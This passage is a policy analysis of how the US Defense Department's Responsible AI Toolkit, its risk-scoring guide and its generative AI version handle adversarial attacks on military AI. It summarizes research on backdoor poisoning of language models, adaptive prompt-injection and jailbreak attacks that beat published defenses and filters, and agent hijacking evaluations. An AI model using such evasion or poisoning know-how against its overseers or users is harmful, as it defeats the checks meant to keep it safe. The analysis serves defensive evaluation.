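Other parts of SHIELD could make up for the weakness of item 5.1. The most promising is the Statement of Concern, a note of a risk or opportunity that the team writes during ideation and tracks until the system is retired. It can be as short as a bullet point of one or two sentences, the minimum suggested in CDAO's *Statements of Concern Worksheet*. The team adds an estimate of impact and likelihood, a way to track the statement's priority, and options for reducing the risk. In the assessment stage, the team must also find a way to measure each concern, with "benchmarks of success and failure".

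For the aircraft detector, a team could write, "An enemy may hide parked aircraft by attaching printed patches." It could rate the impact as high, propose training the model on patched images, and set the benchmark at 70% of normal precision against a patch made for this detector. With these SHIELD entries, the team would reach item 5.1 with a specific attack to run and a score to reach, so a bare "yes" without test results would look inadequate.

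The assessment only works here if somebody on the team thinks of the patch. CDAO provides sample statements, including one about deliberate attack: "Threat actors will exploit vulnerabilities in the architecture of the system." The suggested mitigations are to evaluate those vulnerabilities and adopt a "zero-trust architecture", in which users and devices must keep proving their identity even inside the network. Both are sensible protection against hackers, but the patch would still reach the detector through the camera. A team that copied the sample would record and address a concern about attack, yet leave the detector as easy to fool as before.

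SHIELD also has a matrix that assigns roles for each item, called RASCI after the five kinds of involvement. As Johnson and Hanna define them, the *responsible* person does the work, the *accountable* person gives final approval, *supporting* staff help, *consulted* people must contribute before a decision, and *informed* people hear about it afterwards. The roles include mission commanders, program managers, data scientists, cyber experts and specialists in AI testing. A user can filter the questions by role, so a tester doesn't have to read the items meant for lawyers.

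The matrix makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has dealt with attack, but it doesn't make the checking independent. Johnson and Hanna note that one person may hold several roles, and CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* allows for teams of one. On a very small project, the engineer who ran Program A's weak attack could also approve the result. CDAO could hardly forbid this without shutting out small teams, but it could have advised them to borrow an outside tester.

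The third device is the gate, a label CDAO attached to certain questions, all of which a project should address before it moves to the next stage. CDAO's descriptions of gates are softer than the word suggests. For a shortened version of the Toolkit, CDAO explained that moving on "is not recommended" until the project has addressed these issues. In the webinar *The DoD’s Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, Brooks (2024) described gates as "recommended considerations".

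Projects can also tailor the gates and set their own performance measures and thresholds. For example, two programs could each require 85% accuracy under attack. One could use a standard attack, score 90% and pass, while the other could test more rigorously, score 31% and fail. More rigorous testing therefore makes a program less likely to pass its own gate. CDAO planned a tool for deciding who would be accountable for setting and passing gates, but left it for a future version.

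It is uncertain which of the attack questions are gates. This matters most to teams in a hurry, because the web app has a switch that hides everything except gate items. A team that used the switch would not see the attack question in 5.1 unless it is a gate. If it is a gate, the team can answer "yes", as Program A did. By September 2025, Johnson was presenting a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" that, like the switch, displayed only the most essential questions.

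### Two versions of item 5.2

After the testing questions, the team addresses paperwork and security. CDAO has published two web versions of this item, and the differences in their wording matter.

In one version, CDAO asks whether the team has done a security review, "threat modelling" and risk analysis, and whether it has the relevant security approvals to proceed. The team only has to confirm that the work took place. Threat modeling means working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they would attack. Program A failed to do this when it ignored the possibility that an attacker would know about the filter.

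In the other version, CDAO replaces both questions with an instruction: "Describe the security review process, and the authorization received after its completion." A description is better evidence than a "yes", because a reader can see what the review left out. But the new wording no longer mentions threat modeling, so a team could write two pages about its network security review without considering a printed patch. Combining the two versions would have been better than either, with the team describing its threat model and explaining what the reviewers did with it.

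The second version is more demanding elsewhere too. In its ideation stage, CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* tells the team to document the results of its risk assessment, while the other version asks whether anyone has done one. It also asks the team to describe its discussions with the official who can grant an authority to operate. This involves someone outside the team while the design is still easy to change.

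However, it drops a question about whistleblower protection that appears in the deployment stage of the other version. Such protection would have helped an engineer at Program A who knew how weak the test was. The wording on adversarial attack in item 5.1 is the same in both.

SHIELD comes closest to an outside check in its questions about approvals, which appear at intake, in one version of the testing stage, and at deployment. A program can truthfully claim a cybersecurity approval only if an official has granted it, so the claim depends on more than the program's own assessment. But as with the Pathway's security processes, the approval's value depends on what the official examined.

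### Where the answers go

After finishing the assessment, a team could export its answers as a PDF or as a JSON file, a text format that other software can read. CDAO explained in the web app's help pages that the app stored none of the responses and that these local copies "will be the only copies". Users could send the file to anyone, but the app had no button for submitting it to CDAO, a tester or a senior officer, and users were not required to send it to any of them.

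This arrangement makes sense because a list of the untested weaknesses in an aircraft detector would be valuable to an enemy and should not be kept on a public website. But CDAO could not look through the answers to see how many programs had tested for attack, or notice that a program had stopped at stage 4.

CDAO had planned to come closer to oversight with a dashboard for monitoring progress and risk "across programs and portfolios." Johnson and Hanna listed it as still in development in February 2024, as did Brooks that August, and Johnson was still promising dashboard improvements in September 2025. A dashboard would show senior leaders that a program had answered the question about attacks, but they would need the test report to judge whether the answer was sound.

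The app was later called the "Reliable" AI Toolkit, and CDAO described it as a "self-assessment tool". Its home page at that time recommended creating an account to save projects, and teams could share a workspace with others in their organization. By August 2026 it had become the AI Assurance Toolkit, which CDAO calls a "self-evaluation resource". Shared workspaces make it easier for a colleague to read the answers, but nothing in either description requires anyone outside the project to read them, so a completed SHIELD assessment is, on its own, self-attestation.

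### CDAO's case for a voluntary record

CDAO acknowledges in its guide to the 2023 version that the Toolkit is "currently a voluntary document and process" and does not "possess any legal or policy authority" in itself. A program therefore breaks no rule merely by not using it.

CDAO argues that programs should use the Toolkit anyway because it helps them prepare for other reviews that do have authority. It cites legal reviews and the review for an authority to operate, which cover similar concerns and require similar documents. It also cites Directive 3000.09, which requires projects to show that they have plans for staying consistent with the ethical principles and the Pathway. A completed assessment could be part of that evidence.

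This is a reasonable case. A team that works through SHIELD during ideation may discover the patch problem early enough to choose a different model or add a second sensor. By the time of a formal review, the model is built and most of the money is spent. A good Statement of Concern would also give a reviewer who knows little about AI a specific question to ask. Since the file already exists, the team loses little time by handing it over.

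CDAO also says that a project under scrutiny can use its Toolkit record to "quickly demonstrate" that it has been diligent in finding and reducing risks, so its owners can concentrate on the mission and spend less effort managing the scrutiny. Program B would deserve this benefit, but it should worry a reviewer that Program A could produce the same "yes" just as quickly, and a busy reviewer might well accept it.

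More recently, Johnson has described the Toolkit as a way to document an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for its purpose. An assurance case sets a higher standard than the questionnaire does. It would treat "we tested the detector against adversarial attack" as a claim, and the evidence for it would be the attack, the score and the tester's name.

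In 2024, CDAO was still working out how its record would fit into such reviews. Johnson and Hanna planned a version of the Toolkit for Directive 3000.09, with "mock reviews" to refine the paperwork. Six months later, Brooks still listed Toolkit versions to support "approvals and reviews" as future work.

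## Risk scoring in the Defense AI Guide on Risk

During ideation, a team using SHIELD has to score its risks and decide which to deal with first. CDAO refers teams to the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) "and other risk management frameworks", so a team that uses the Toolkit may choose a different method. CDAO lists DAGR under the Pathway's task on AI security guidance, but the guide covers every kind of risk an AI project might face, from bad publicity to energy use, and scores adversarial attacks the same way as the rest.

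### From a list of risks to a number

CDAO sorts risks into six factors, abbreviated as STOPES: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. The team lists its risks and puts each under one factor. An attack on an aircraft detector could go under technological factors, which include a capability being "inoperable, compromised or operating incorrectly", or under operational factors, which cover the effects of military operations and outside events.

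The team then decides what it will count as an extreme, major, modest or minor consequence, since CDAO leaves those definitions to the assessors. It estimates the probability of each risk using four bands and reads the score from a matrix. In CDAO's worked example, an extreme consequence scores 12 when it is likely and 4 when it is very unlikely. Numbering both scales from 1 to 4 and multiplying gives exactly those scores. If the same rule holds throughout, the full matrix is:

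| Probability | Minor (1) | Modest (2) | Major (3) | Extreme (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely, about 0–20% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Unlikely, about 21–50% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Likely, about 51–80% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Very likely, about 81–100% (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The team adds up the scores under each factor. For example, three technological risks scoring 1, 3 and 3 sum to 7. The team then chooses a response to each risk (accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid), estimates the probability and consequence again, and looks up the new score, which is the residual risk. Finally, it adds up the residual scores under each factor.

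CDAO sets no passing score. It gives a sample limit under which every risk must score below 6 and the sum for each factor must be below 30. The web version of the sample also requires "zero risk of human and environmental harm". If a system exceeds the limits its stakeholders chose, they should "appropriately" escalate the decision to field it, but CDAO does not name an official who should receive it.

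### Scoring a printed patch

Suppose the aircraft detector's team lists the risk that an enemy will hide parked bombers under printed patches. The team rates the consequence as extreme and the probability as likely, for a score of 12. After deciding to retrain the model on patched images, it scores the risk again. A missed bomber is as dangerous as before, so only the probability rating can change. "Unlikely" gives 8, still too high for the sample limit, and "very unlikely" gives 4, which is low enough. The result therefore depends on whether the team puts the probability above or below roughly 20%.

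CDAO does not require a test result to support the lower estimate, so the team could change its rating on the day it chose the mitigation, before anyone had retrained the model. In the same SHIELD item, CDAO asks how the team will measure error rates and failure modes, but does not specify how the answer affects the score.

A test would improve the estimate only if the testers were skilled. Programs A and B tested identical detectors, A with a weak attack and B with a strong one. Counting all errors under attack, A's detector failed on 10% of images and B's on 69%. If each team used its failure rate as the probability, A would rate the risk "very unlikely" and score it 4, while B would rate it "likely" and score it 12. A's score would be below the limit of 6, but B would have to escalate the same detector.

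The new score should also depend on which response the team chooses. Accepting the risk should leave the score at 12, because the detector has not changed. Transferring it, perhaps through a contract that makes the vendor pay for failures, shifts the financial loss but leaves the patch just as effective. CDAO's steps call for a new score after every response, but neither accepting nor transferring the risk gives the team a reason to lower its probability estimate.

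The limit on sums can also penalize a thorough team. If the team lists eight separate attacks under the technological factor and reduces each to 4, the sum is 32 and the system fails to meet the sample limit. Another team could list them all as "adversarial attack", score that one entry 4 and stay well within the limit. Under the multiplication rule, every score in the "very unlikely" row is below 6, so a team that gave all its risks that rating would meet the limit for single risks however bad the consequences were.

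The condition of zero human harm might block some of these systems. An air base that fails to detect enemy bombers can lose people, and no box in the matrix stands for zero. Read literally, the condition would rule out most systems that matter in combat. A decision maker would have to drop it or interpret it loosely, and CDAO gives no advice on how.

### Risk passed on from another system

Many AI systems take their input from other AI systems, so CDAO includes these dependencies in the scoring. The team estimates the strength of the dependency as a percentage, multiplies the first system's residual sum for each factor by that percentage, and adds the results to the second system's sums. In CDAO's example, the strength is 30%, so the first system's social sum of 7 adds 2.1 to the second system's social sum. The first system also adds 0.3 to the second system's economic sum, raising it from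 4 to 4.3. When two systems depend on each other, the team does the calculation in both directions, and the percentages can differ, as in CDAO's example of 30% one way and 70% the other.

This is sensible, since a weakness in a detector can affect other systems that use its output. Suppose a planning tool chooses targets from the detector's output, and the team sets the dependency at 30%. A patch risk scored at 12 adds 3.6 to the planning tool's technological sum, and one scored at 4 adds 1.2. An untested low guess about the detector therefore also lowers the score of the planning tool, whose team may never have heard of the patch.

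The percentage is hard to interpret for an attack. If a patch hides a bomber from the detector and the planning tool has no other source, the tool will miss that bomber every time. CDAO explains how to use the 30% but not how to estimate it. Because the passed-on amount goes straight into the factor sum, the limit of 6 on single risks doesn't apply to it. A risk that would have stopped the detector could add 3.6 points to a sum that is allowed to reach almost 30. CDAO also lets the assessors decide whether to count the passed-on risk.

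### Probability when the opponent chooses

Scoring probability against consequence is normal practice in engineering. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) compares two older versions of this method. The military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines probability by how often something will happen "in the life of an item", while a NASA standard uses percentage bands and counts anything above 80% as near certainty.

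CDAO expresses likelihood as a percentage but doesn't specify the period it covers. Suppose an enemy has an independent 5% chance of fooling the detector each month. The chance of succeeding at least once is 46% over a year and 95% over five years. The same risk would be rated very unlikely over a month, unlikely over a year and very likely over five years. With an extreme consequence, it would score 4, 8 or 16 respectively. Specifying the period would fix this.

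It would be harder to fix the problem that an attack requires a decision by somebody. A worn bearing does not fail because an engineer has rated its failure as unlikely, but an enemy who learns that a base has neglected patches has a reason to print some. The probability in DAGR's matrix combines two quantities:

chance of a successful attack = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

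Suppose a detector fails 69% of the time under a good attack, and the team guesses that the chance of an attempt is 25%. The product is about 17%, which is "very unlikely" and scores 4. A much better detector that fails only 10% of the time has a product of 2.5% and also scores 4. The scores no longer distinguish the two detectors, and the weak one passes because of a guess about the enemy's plans.

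That guess is also unlikely to hold. An enemy gains from attacking when

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt

If hiding the bombers is worth ten times the cost of the patches, an attack is worthwhile for the enemy whenever its chance of success is above 10%. At 69%, the team should expect an attempt and put the overall chance of a successful attack near 69%, not 17%. If retraining cut the chance of success to 5%, a patch attack would no longer be worthwhile and the enemy might not try one. A good defense can therefore justify a large drop in the score, but the team has to show that the defense works before assuming that it will deter the enemy.

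The enemy might also switch to another method. Suppose patches would work 69% of the time and poisoned training data 40%. If retraining cuts the success rate of patches to 5%, the enemy's best chance falls only to 40%, because it can turn to poisoning. A team that had rated poisoning "very unlikely" because patches were easier would then need to raise that rating. CDAO tells teams to score each risk again after choosing a response to it, but it doesn't tell them to check whether that response makes another attack more attractive.

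Researchers who study terrorism have argued about this for years. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* reported on a study by three West Point professors, who warned that methods based on the probabilities of uncertain hazards may miss the effect of an intelligent attacker's intent. Brown and Cox (2011) went further in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, arguing that attackers often know things the defender doesn't, so the defender can't assign valid probabilities to actions that depend on that knowledge. For example, an enemy knows whether it has stolen a copy of the detector, but the team scoring the risk probably doesn't.

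In 2008, Cox and colleagues proposed an alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then picks the defense with the best resulting outcome. For the detector, the defender could compare retraining with adding a second sensor, assuming in each case that the enemy will use the attack that works best against that defense.

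The FAIR Institute, which promotes quantitative analysis of cyber risk, disputes the idea that an intelligent enemy undermines numerical estimates. Its *Intelligent Adversaries* points out that attackers don't become less intelligent when defenders use words instead of numbers, and that following standard best practices too closely can show attackers what to expect. Both points are fair, and they count against simply deleting DAGR's percentages and keeping its labels, but they don't justify a single percentage that hides two separate judgments.

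As the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains, NIST's guide to assessing risk in information systems already had one rating for the likelihood that somebody starts an attack and another for the likelihood that the attack does harm. It then combined the two. CDAO could have used the same split and required a test result for the second rating, though the test would still need skilled attackers. For a cheap attack such as a printed patch, the cautious approach would be to assume that an enemy will try it and score only its chance of success.

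### Data first, security third

CDAO also recommends an order for dealing with risks: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation, abbreviated as DISARM. Each level depends on the ones before it. CDAO warns that teams cannot expect to control risk at the higher levels if they haven't dealt with the lower ones, and that they must keep returning to the lower levels as the project goes on.

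Checking the data first makes sense as a defense against data poisoning, because securing servers and passwords will not remove a backdoor in the training images. But CDAO says it starts with the data to reduce bias and make the system valid, reliable and effective. It does not mention that an enemy may have tampered with the images.

The order of the levels is less helpful for evasion. A team could do excellent work on the first two levels and leave the detector just as easy to fool. A printed patch might belong under security, the third level, or under model operation, the last, because it takes effect while the model is running. A team that worked through the levels in order and ran short of time could easily fail to consider it.

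In explaining the factors, the hierarchy and the scoring, CDAO doesn't make clear where attacks on machine learning belong, and it never mentions evasion, data poisoning, model extraction or prompt injection. It comes closest with the "compromised" capability under the technological factor and with cyber risks in the supply chain, but a team could take both to mean ordinary hacking. CDAO includes "secure and resilient" among seven qualities of trustworthy AI that it takes from NIST, but doesn't list specific threats there. It also suggested that later editions might have profiles, with separate sets of risks and questions for different kinds of users. It gave cybersecurity as one example, which would have been a natural place to name attacks on machine learning.

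### A discussion aid and a missing framework

CDAO describes DAGR's guiding questions as a starting point for "effective risk dialogue". It states that they are not "go/no-go criteria" and do not amount to an authority to operate, and it never presents DAGR as proof that a system is safe. It repeatedly makes the decision maker responsible for setting acceptable levels of risk. It also warns that risk shifts over a system's life, and that an AI system and its environment influence each other. For example, an enemy who finds out about a detector may start printing patches to fool it, but the scoring has no step for this.

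The method is useful as an aid to discussion. If a pilot calls a patch attack likely and an engineer calls it very unlikely, they will have to explain why, and it may emerge that the engineer has never tried one. The score becomes a problem when somebody copies it onto a briefing slide without the reasoning behind it. A 4 against a limit of 6 looks like a measurement, even if it began as one person's hunch. The decision maker who sets the limit may also be the program manager, in which case the program produces both the score and the standard it has to meet, and the result is a form of self-attestation.

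In its summary of the Toolkit, CDAO promised to expand DAGR into a "DoD-specific AI Risk Management Framework" with NIST in fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna said the tools to support DAGR were still in development. Brooks said the same in August, and his list of next steps included versions of the Toolkit for generative AI but no risk framework.

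The generative AI version came out that December and appears on CDAO's 2026 public list of resources. The entries around it include no department-specific risk framework. One may exist on an internal network or under another title, but there is no public sign that CDAO and NIST finished it. The Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, issued in 2025, covers cybersecurity rather than the full range of risks in DAGR.

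## The 2024 generative AI version and the list of tools

The 2023 Toolkit covers AI in general, and its testing questions suit an aircraft detector better than a chatbot. The deputy secretary had already set up a separate group, Task Force Lima, inside CDAO in August 2023 to work on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. CDAO published guidelines on generative AI in April 2024 and a generative AI version of the Toolkit that December.

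According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the new version keeps the structure and much of the content of the old one. It adds new or modified questions, 33 more tools and a prescreening guide that helps users decide whether they need generative AI at all. The guide may improve security more than it appears to. For example, an analyst who only wants to find every foreign news report that mentions a certain airfield could use a keyword search, which isn't vulnerable to instructions hidden in the reports.

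### What CDAO means by a guardrail

CDAO's April "Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence" labels adversarial robustness a guardrail. In ordinary English, a guardrail stops people from doing something dangerous, while a guideline suggests how to do something. A guardrail in this ordinary sense might forbid a team from connecting a chatbot to email until outsiders have tried to hijack it with hostile documents.

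CDAO uses the word "guardrail" more loosely. Its December announcement describes the guidelines and guardrails together as guidance that helps components address risks "proactively". It doesn't set a minimum score for guardrails or name an official who can stop a project that crosses one. Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, referred to "our rules" in the announcement, but CDAO also calls the new Toolkit a "technical resource" for a "federated approach", which leaves much of the governing to the components. The difference between a guideline and a guardrail therefore seems to be one of emphasis. By calling robustness a guardrail, CDAO signals that it takes attack seriously, but it doesn't specify what a program must prove.

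The guardrails were also unfinished. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the same month as the new Toolkit, lists security vulnerabilities and "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems that limit where the department can use generative AI. Its next steps include continuing to "build and harmonize" the guidelines and guardrails, and helping other agencies develop security standards for the technology. Programs did not yet have an agreed standard for resisting prompt injection.

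Components can give such guidance more force by putting it in their own orders. The U.S. Marine Corps refers to the guidelines in its guidance on generative AI, which covers every type of model subject to the risks that CDAO identified. This reference to CDAO's risks defines what the Marine Corps guidance covers but does not order anyone to test for them.

The department has gone further in one small field, public affairs. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an instruction, so it binds the components. It requires them to ensure that AI tools are assessed before public affairs staff use them and monitored afterwards. They must also comply with a CDAO memorandum of July 12, 2024.

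The same instruction requires staff to report new, repetitive and unexpected outputs, along with the prompts that produced them, because repetition can be a sign that someone has compromised the model. Unlike a SHIELD assessment, these reports must go outside the team, to the component's chief information officer and the office that oversees its use of AI. But staff can only report what they notice, and a summary that leaves out an airfield may look normal.

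### From "been tested" to "has established"

In 2023, CDAO asked whether a team had tested its system for robustness. In item 5.1.3 of the generative AI version, it asks *how* testing "has established" robustness and labels the item a gate.

This is an improvement, because a bare "yes" no longer answers the question and "established" covers the result as well as the activity. A team whose chatbot had failed under every attack would have to explain how those failures established robustness. Program B would struggle to answer for its detector, though Program A could still describe its weak attack and report 90%.

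"Established" also promises more than testing can deliver, even when every attack fails. Suppose a team gives its news summarizer 300 hostile documents, chosen at random from some large collection, and none of them works. If p is the share of the whole collection that would work, the highest value of p that fits this result at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

The team can therefore say only that, at most, about one such document in a hundred would succeed. That sounds reassuring until the enemy plants a lot of documents. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

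1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 300, the probability of at least one failure is about 95%. A perfect score on 300 documents is therefore consistent with a 95% chance of failure against an enemy who plants 300 more. This calculation also assumes that the enemy's documents resemble those in the team's collection, and the 1% would not apply if the enemy wrote more effective ones.

### Attack during acquisition

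None of the 2023 questions covered attack at the stage when a team develops or buys its system. CDAO fills this gap with item 4.1.4, another gate, which covers the vendor's safeguards, tampering with open-source components, data poisoning, checks on inputs, and prompt injection. This is a good stage for the item because a team can still choose another vendor.

Few program offices will train a large language model themselves. Almost all will buy access to one or download it, and depend on whatever resistance to attack the vendor has built in. The vendor can usually supply test results, but these apply only to the model as tested. A team that connects the model to a document store and an email account has built a different system that gives an attacker new ways in.

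Tampering with open-source components is the easiest of the five to check. A publisher can issue a cryptographic fingerprint of a model file, and a team can confirm that its download matches. This catches a file altered in transit, but if the publisher's own training data contained a backdoor, the fingerprint will still match.

Poisoning is harder because the buyer seldom sees the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much of that data an attacker would have to control. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents designed to make the model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those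 documents were roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The experiment suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, at least to plant simple backdoors in models of this size. Many people had assumed the opposite, which would have made large models safer. A team is also unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents by looking through a sample of the data, even if the vendor allows it. To answer honestly about poisoning, most programs would have to describe what the vendor does to keep its data clean and admit that they can't verify it.

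The usual input check is a filter that screens text for prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions, before the text reaches the model. The filter's placement matters a lot. In the news example, a filter on what the analyst types would miss the hostile line, which arrives inside a report. The filter is also usually a model, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past it.

A team that answered 4.1.4 carefully would know a good deal about its defenses. Section 5.1.3 covers whether those defenses work, so the two answers should refer to each other. A team repeats Program A's mistake if it relies on a filter under 4.1.4 but the attacks it describes under 5.1.3 were not designed with that filter in mind.

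### Permission to skip

CDAO tells users of the generative AI version that they may "pick and choose" among its items, and it calls the gates "recommended". A team can therefore leave out 4.1.4 and 5.1.3, the two items that deal most directly with attack, and still say it used the Toolkit.

There is a case for letting teams choose which questions to work through. An outsider has few ways to attack a chatbot that helps staff rephrase their own unclassified emails and has no access to documents or other software, so its team might reasonably spend its time on privacy. Task Force Lima also wanted units to keep trying generative AI in small pilots, and a team of three running a month-long pilot can't work through every question in the document.

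But the freedom to skip an item works best when the person deciding understands what the item is for, and many people who buy software are unfamiliar with prompt injection. A team that has never heard of it is the most likely to skip the question, though it would learn the most from answering. CDAO could have asked teams to record a reason for each gate they skipped, such as "The model reads only text written by its user." A team could write that in a minute, and a reviewer could check it. If the team later connected the model to a document store, anyone who reread the reason would see that it no longer held.

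### Seven tools for testing attack

CDAO supplies both versions of the Toolkit with a list of tools. Seven of them concern adversarial attack:

| Tool | What it does | What a tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | Runs evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks, and includes some defenses | How far accuracy falls under a chosen attack |
| Foolbox | Looks for small changes to an input that alter the model's answer | The size of the smallest change it found |
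| Counterfit | Runs attacks from other libraries through one set of commands | Which attacks succeeded |
| TextAttack | Changes words or characters to mislead a model that processes text | The success rate and the share of words changed |
| Garak | Sends prepared hostile prompts to a language model and scores the replies | The failure rate for each type of prompt |
| APRICOT | Supplies more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches | How a detector copes with those patches |
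| Armory | Runs attacks against defenses in repeatable scenarios | Performance with and without an attack |

A skilled tester could do a lot with these tools, but they measure quite different things. A good result from Foolbox means that the software had to change an image a lot before the model got it wrong. That is of limited help in judging how well the model would handle a printed patch, which changes a small area completely. TextAttack suits a model that sorts messages into categories better than one that writes summaries. Of the seven tools, only Garak was designed mainly for the chatbots and other language models that the generative AI version covers, and most of its prompts are fixed in advance.

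CDAO recommends Armory for measuring a model's uncertainty on ordinary inputs. This advice is puzzling because researchers built Armory to test how models perform under attack. Measuring uncertainty is still useful, since an analyst should know when a detector's output is uncertain. But a team that followed the advice could run Armory only on untouched images and report that it had used the tool. A reader who knew Armory by reputation would probably assume that the team had run attacks.

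CDAO recommends the images in APRICOT for training. This is sensible, but a team can't fairly test a model on the same images it was trained on. The team would have to reserve some images for testing, preferably all the images of certain patches, so that the test doesn't just show patches from the training set at new angles.

The collection also has a narrower purpose than its description suggests. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) designed patches to make three particular detectors report objects that weren't there, then printed the patches and photographed them in public places. An air force that wants to protect decoys from exposure, or to confuse an enemy's count, might care about false objects. But a team worried about hidden bombers needs patches designed to make its own detector miss real aircraft. Training on APRICOT's photographs might help a little with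 that, but it would need testing.

A disclaimer on CDAO's *RAI Tools List*, the web version of the list, describes the roughly 70 tools as examples of the kind a team should use for each activity in SHIELD. It says that listing a tool is neither an endorsement nor an approval, and department staff must still go through the normal approval process before using one. CDAO also expected to replace many of the tools with ones the department would develop or buy.

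The disclaimer is reasonable, because open-source software can carry malicious code and a network administrator has good reason to question requests to install an attack library. But it means a program can't cite the list as evidence that its choice of tool was adequate. The program also has to arrange its own approval for software that its network may be set up to block, and a team with a deadline might settle for whichever tool was already available.

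### When the attacker adapts

Tools like these come with ready-made attacks, and the makers of a defense can usually find out which ones. They can then adjust the defense, deliberately or not, until those attacks fail. A determined enemy would study the defense and change the attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how much this matters for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They examined 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). The defenses covered the main approaches: careful wording of the model's instructions, further training, filters, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

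The team then attacked the defenses again, adapting to each one. It used three kinds of automated search and ran a contest for human attackers that drew more than 500 participants. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the 12 defenses. The human attackers beat every defense they faced.

Most of these defenses were therefore nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on who attacked them. Their inventors had mostly tested them against fixed collections of known attacks, as a program would if it ran a scanner with its standard prompts, so the difference does not imply that they were dishonest. A program that had bought one of these defenses in 2024 could have answered item 5.1.3 with a published paper and an attack success rate close to zero.

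The US AI Safety Institute (2025), then part of NIST, found a similar gap in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published about a month after CDAO's generative AI version. The institute used a public set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent handles things like email and bank payments while reading material that an attacker may have planted. The strongest attack that came with the test hijacked the agent 11% of the time. After red-teamers developed new attacks for that particular model, the strongest one hijacked the same agent 81% of the time.

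The institute also repeated attacks, because a model's replies vary between attempts. The average success rate across the attacker's goals rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. A report that gives only the single-attempt rate will therefore make a system look safer than it is against an enemy who can keep trying.

A much larger contest illustrates the same point. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the public attacked 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Of 1.8 million attempts, a little over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. That figure could falsely reassure a program manager, because if each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failure and copy one another, but the study found that most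 agents broke most of the targeted rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

These attackers could send the system many messages and see how it replied, and some of them knew how the defense worked. An enemy might lack these advantages, since it can't easily test a chatbot on a classified network and may get only one chance to plant a document before somebody notices. A defense that adaptive attackers often beat can still be useful, because it can stop attackers with less skill or patience.

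However, many military systems use commercial or open-source models, and an enemy can practice attacks on a copy of the same model. In March 2025, Apostol Vassilev, who led NIST's taxonomy of attacks, said in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) that the "number and power of attacks are greater than the available mitigation techniques". Defenses may have improved since then, but a program that believes its own defense is an exception should be able to name a capable attacker who tried to break it and failed.

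Few small programs could pay for such an attacker. One way around this may be Task Force Lima's recommendation to place test and evaluation teams inside generative AI pilots. If those teams reported to someone other than the program manager and chose the attacks themselves, a pilot program's staff could answer item 5.1.3 much better than they could with a downloaded scanner. But the task force's public summary proposes the teams as a way to help pilots succeed, and doesn't say whom they would report to or whether they could hold a pilot back.

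## How the worksheets have been used

Little is public about what happens when a program works through CDAO's questions. The record consists mainly of a review by the office that wrote the earlier worksheets, a supplier's web page, announcements about a red-teaming pilot, and slides from a few talks. None of these contains a completed SHIELD assessment.

### The worksheets behind the Toolkit

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) released its Responsible AI Guidelines on November 15, 2021, according to *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. DIU invites companies to bid on a military problem, pays the winners to build a prototype over a year or two, and helps the military customer buy more if the prototype works. DIU's worksheets cover planning, development and deployment.

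During development, contractors had to explain how they would prevent data manipulation, according to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance* reported that many of DIU's other steps also concerned protecting data from attack or preventing bias.

CDAO includes a similar question in the Toolkit's responsibility flows questionnaire, where the team has to say whether it has a plan to stop people from tampering with data or the model's outputs, on purpose or by accident, and who will carry it out. Including outputs is useful because a printed patch changes what an aircraft detector reports without changing any stored data. But a team can supply a plan much more easily than a test result. It could answer the question in full by restricting who may edit its training images and putting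 a security officer in charge. Those steps would make poisoning harder, but the patch would work as well as before.

### Binding only by contract

Accounts differ on whether contractors had to use DIU's worksheets. The Batch described them as guidelines that contractors "must follow". Jared Dunnmon, then DIU's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that DIU offered them "not as DoD policy, but as guidelines". Some companies were confused enough to bring in their lawyers.

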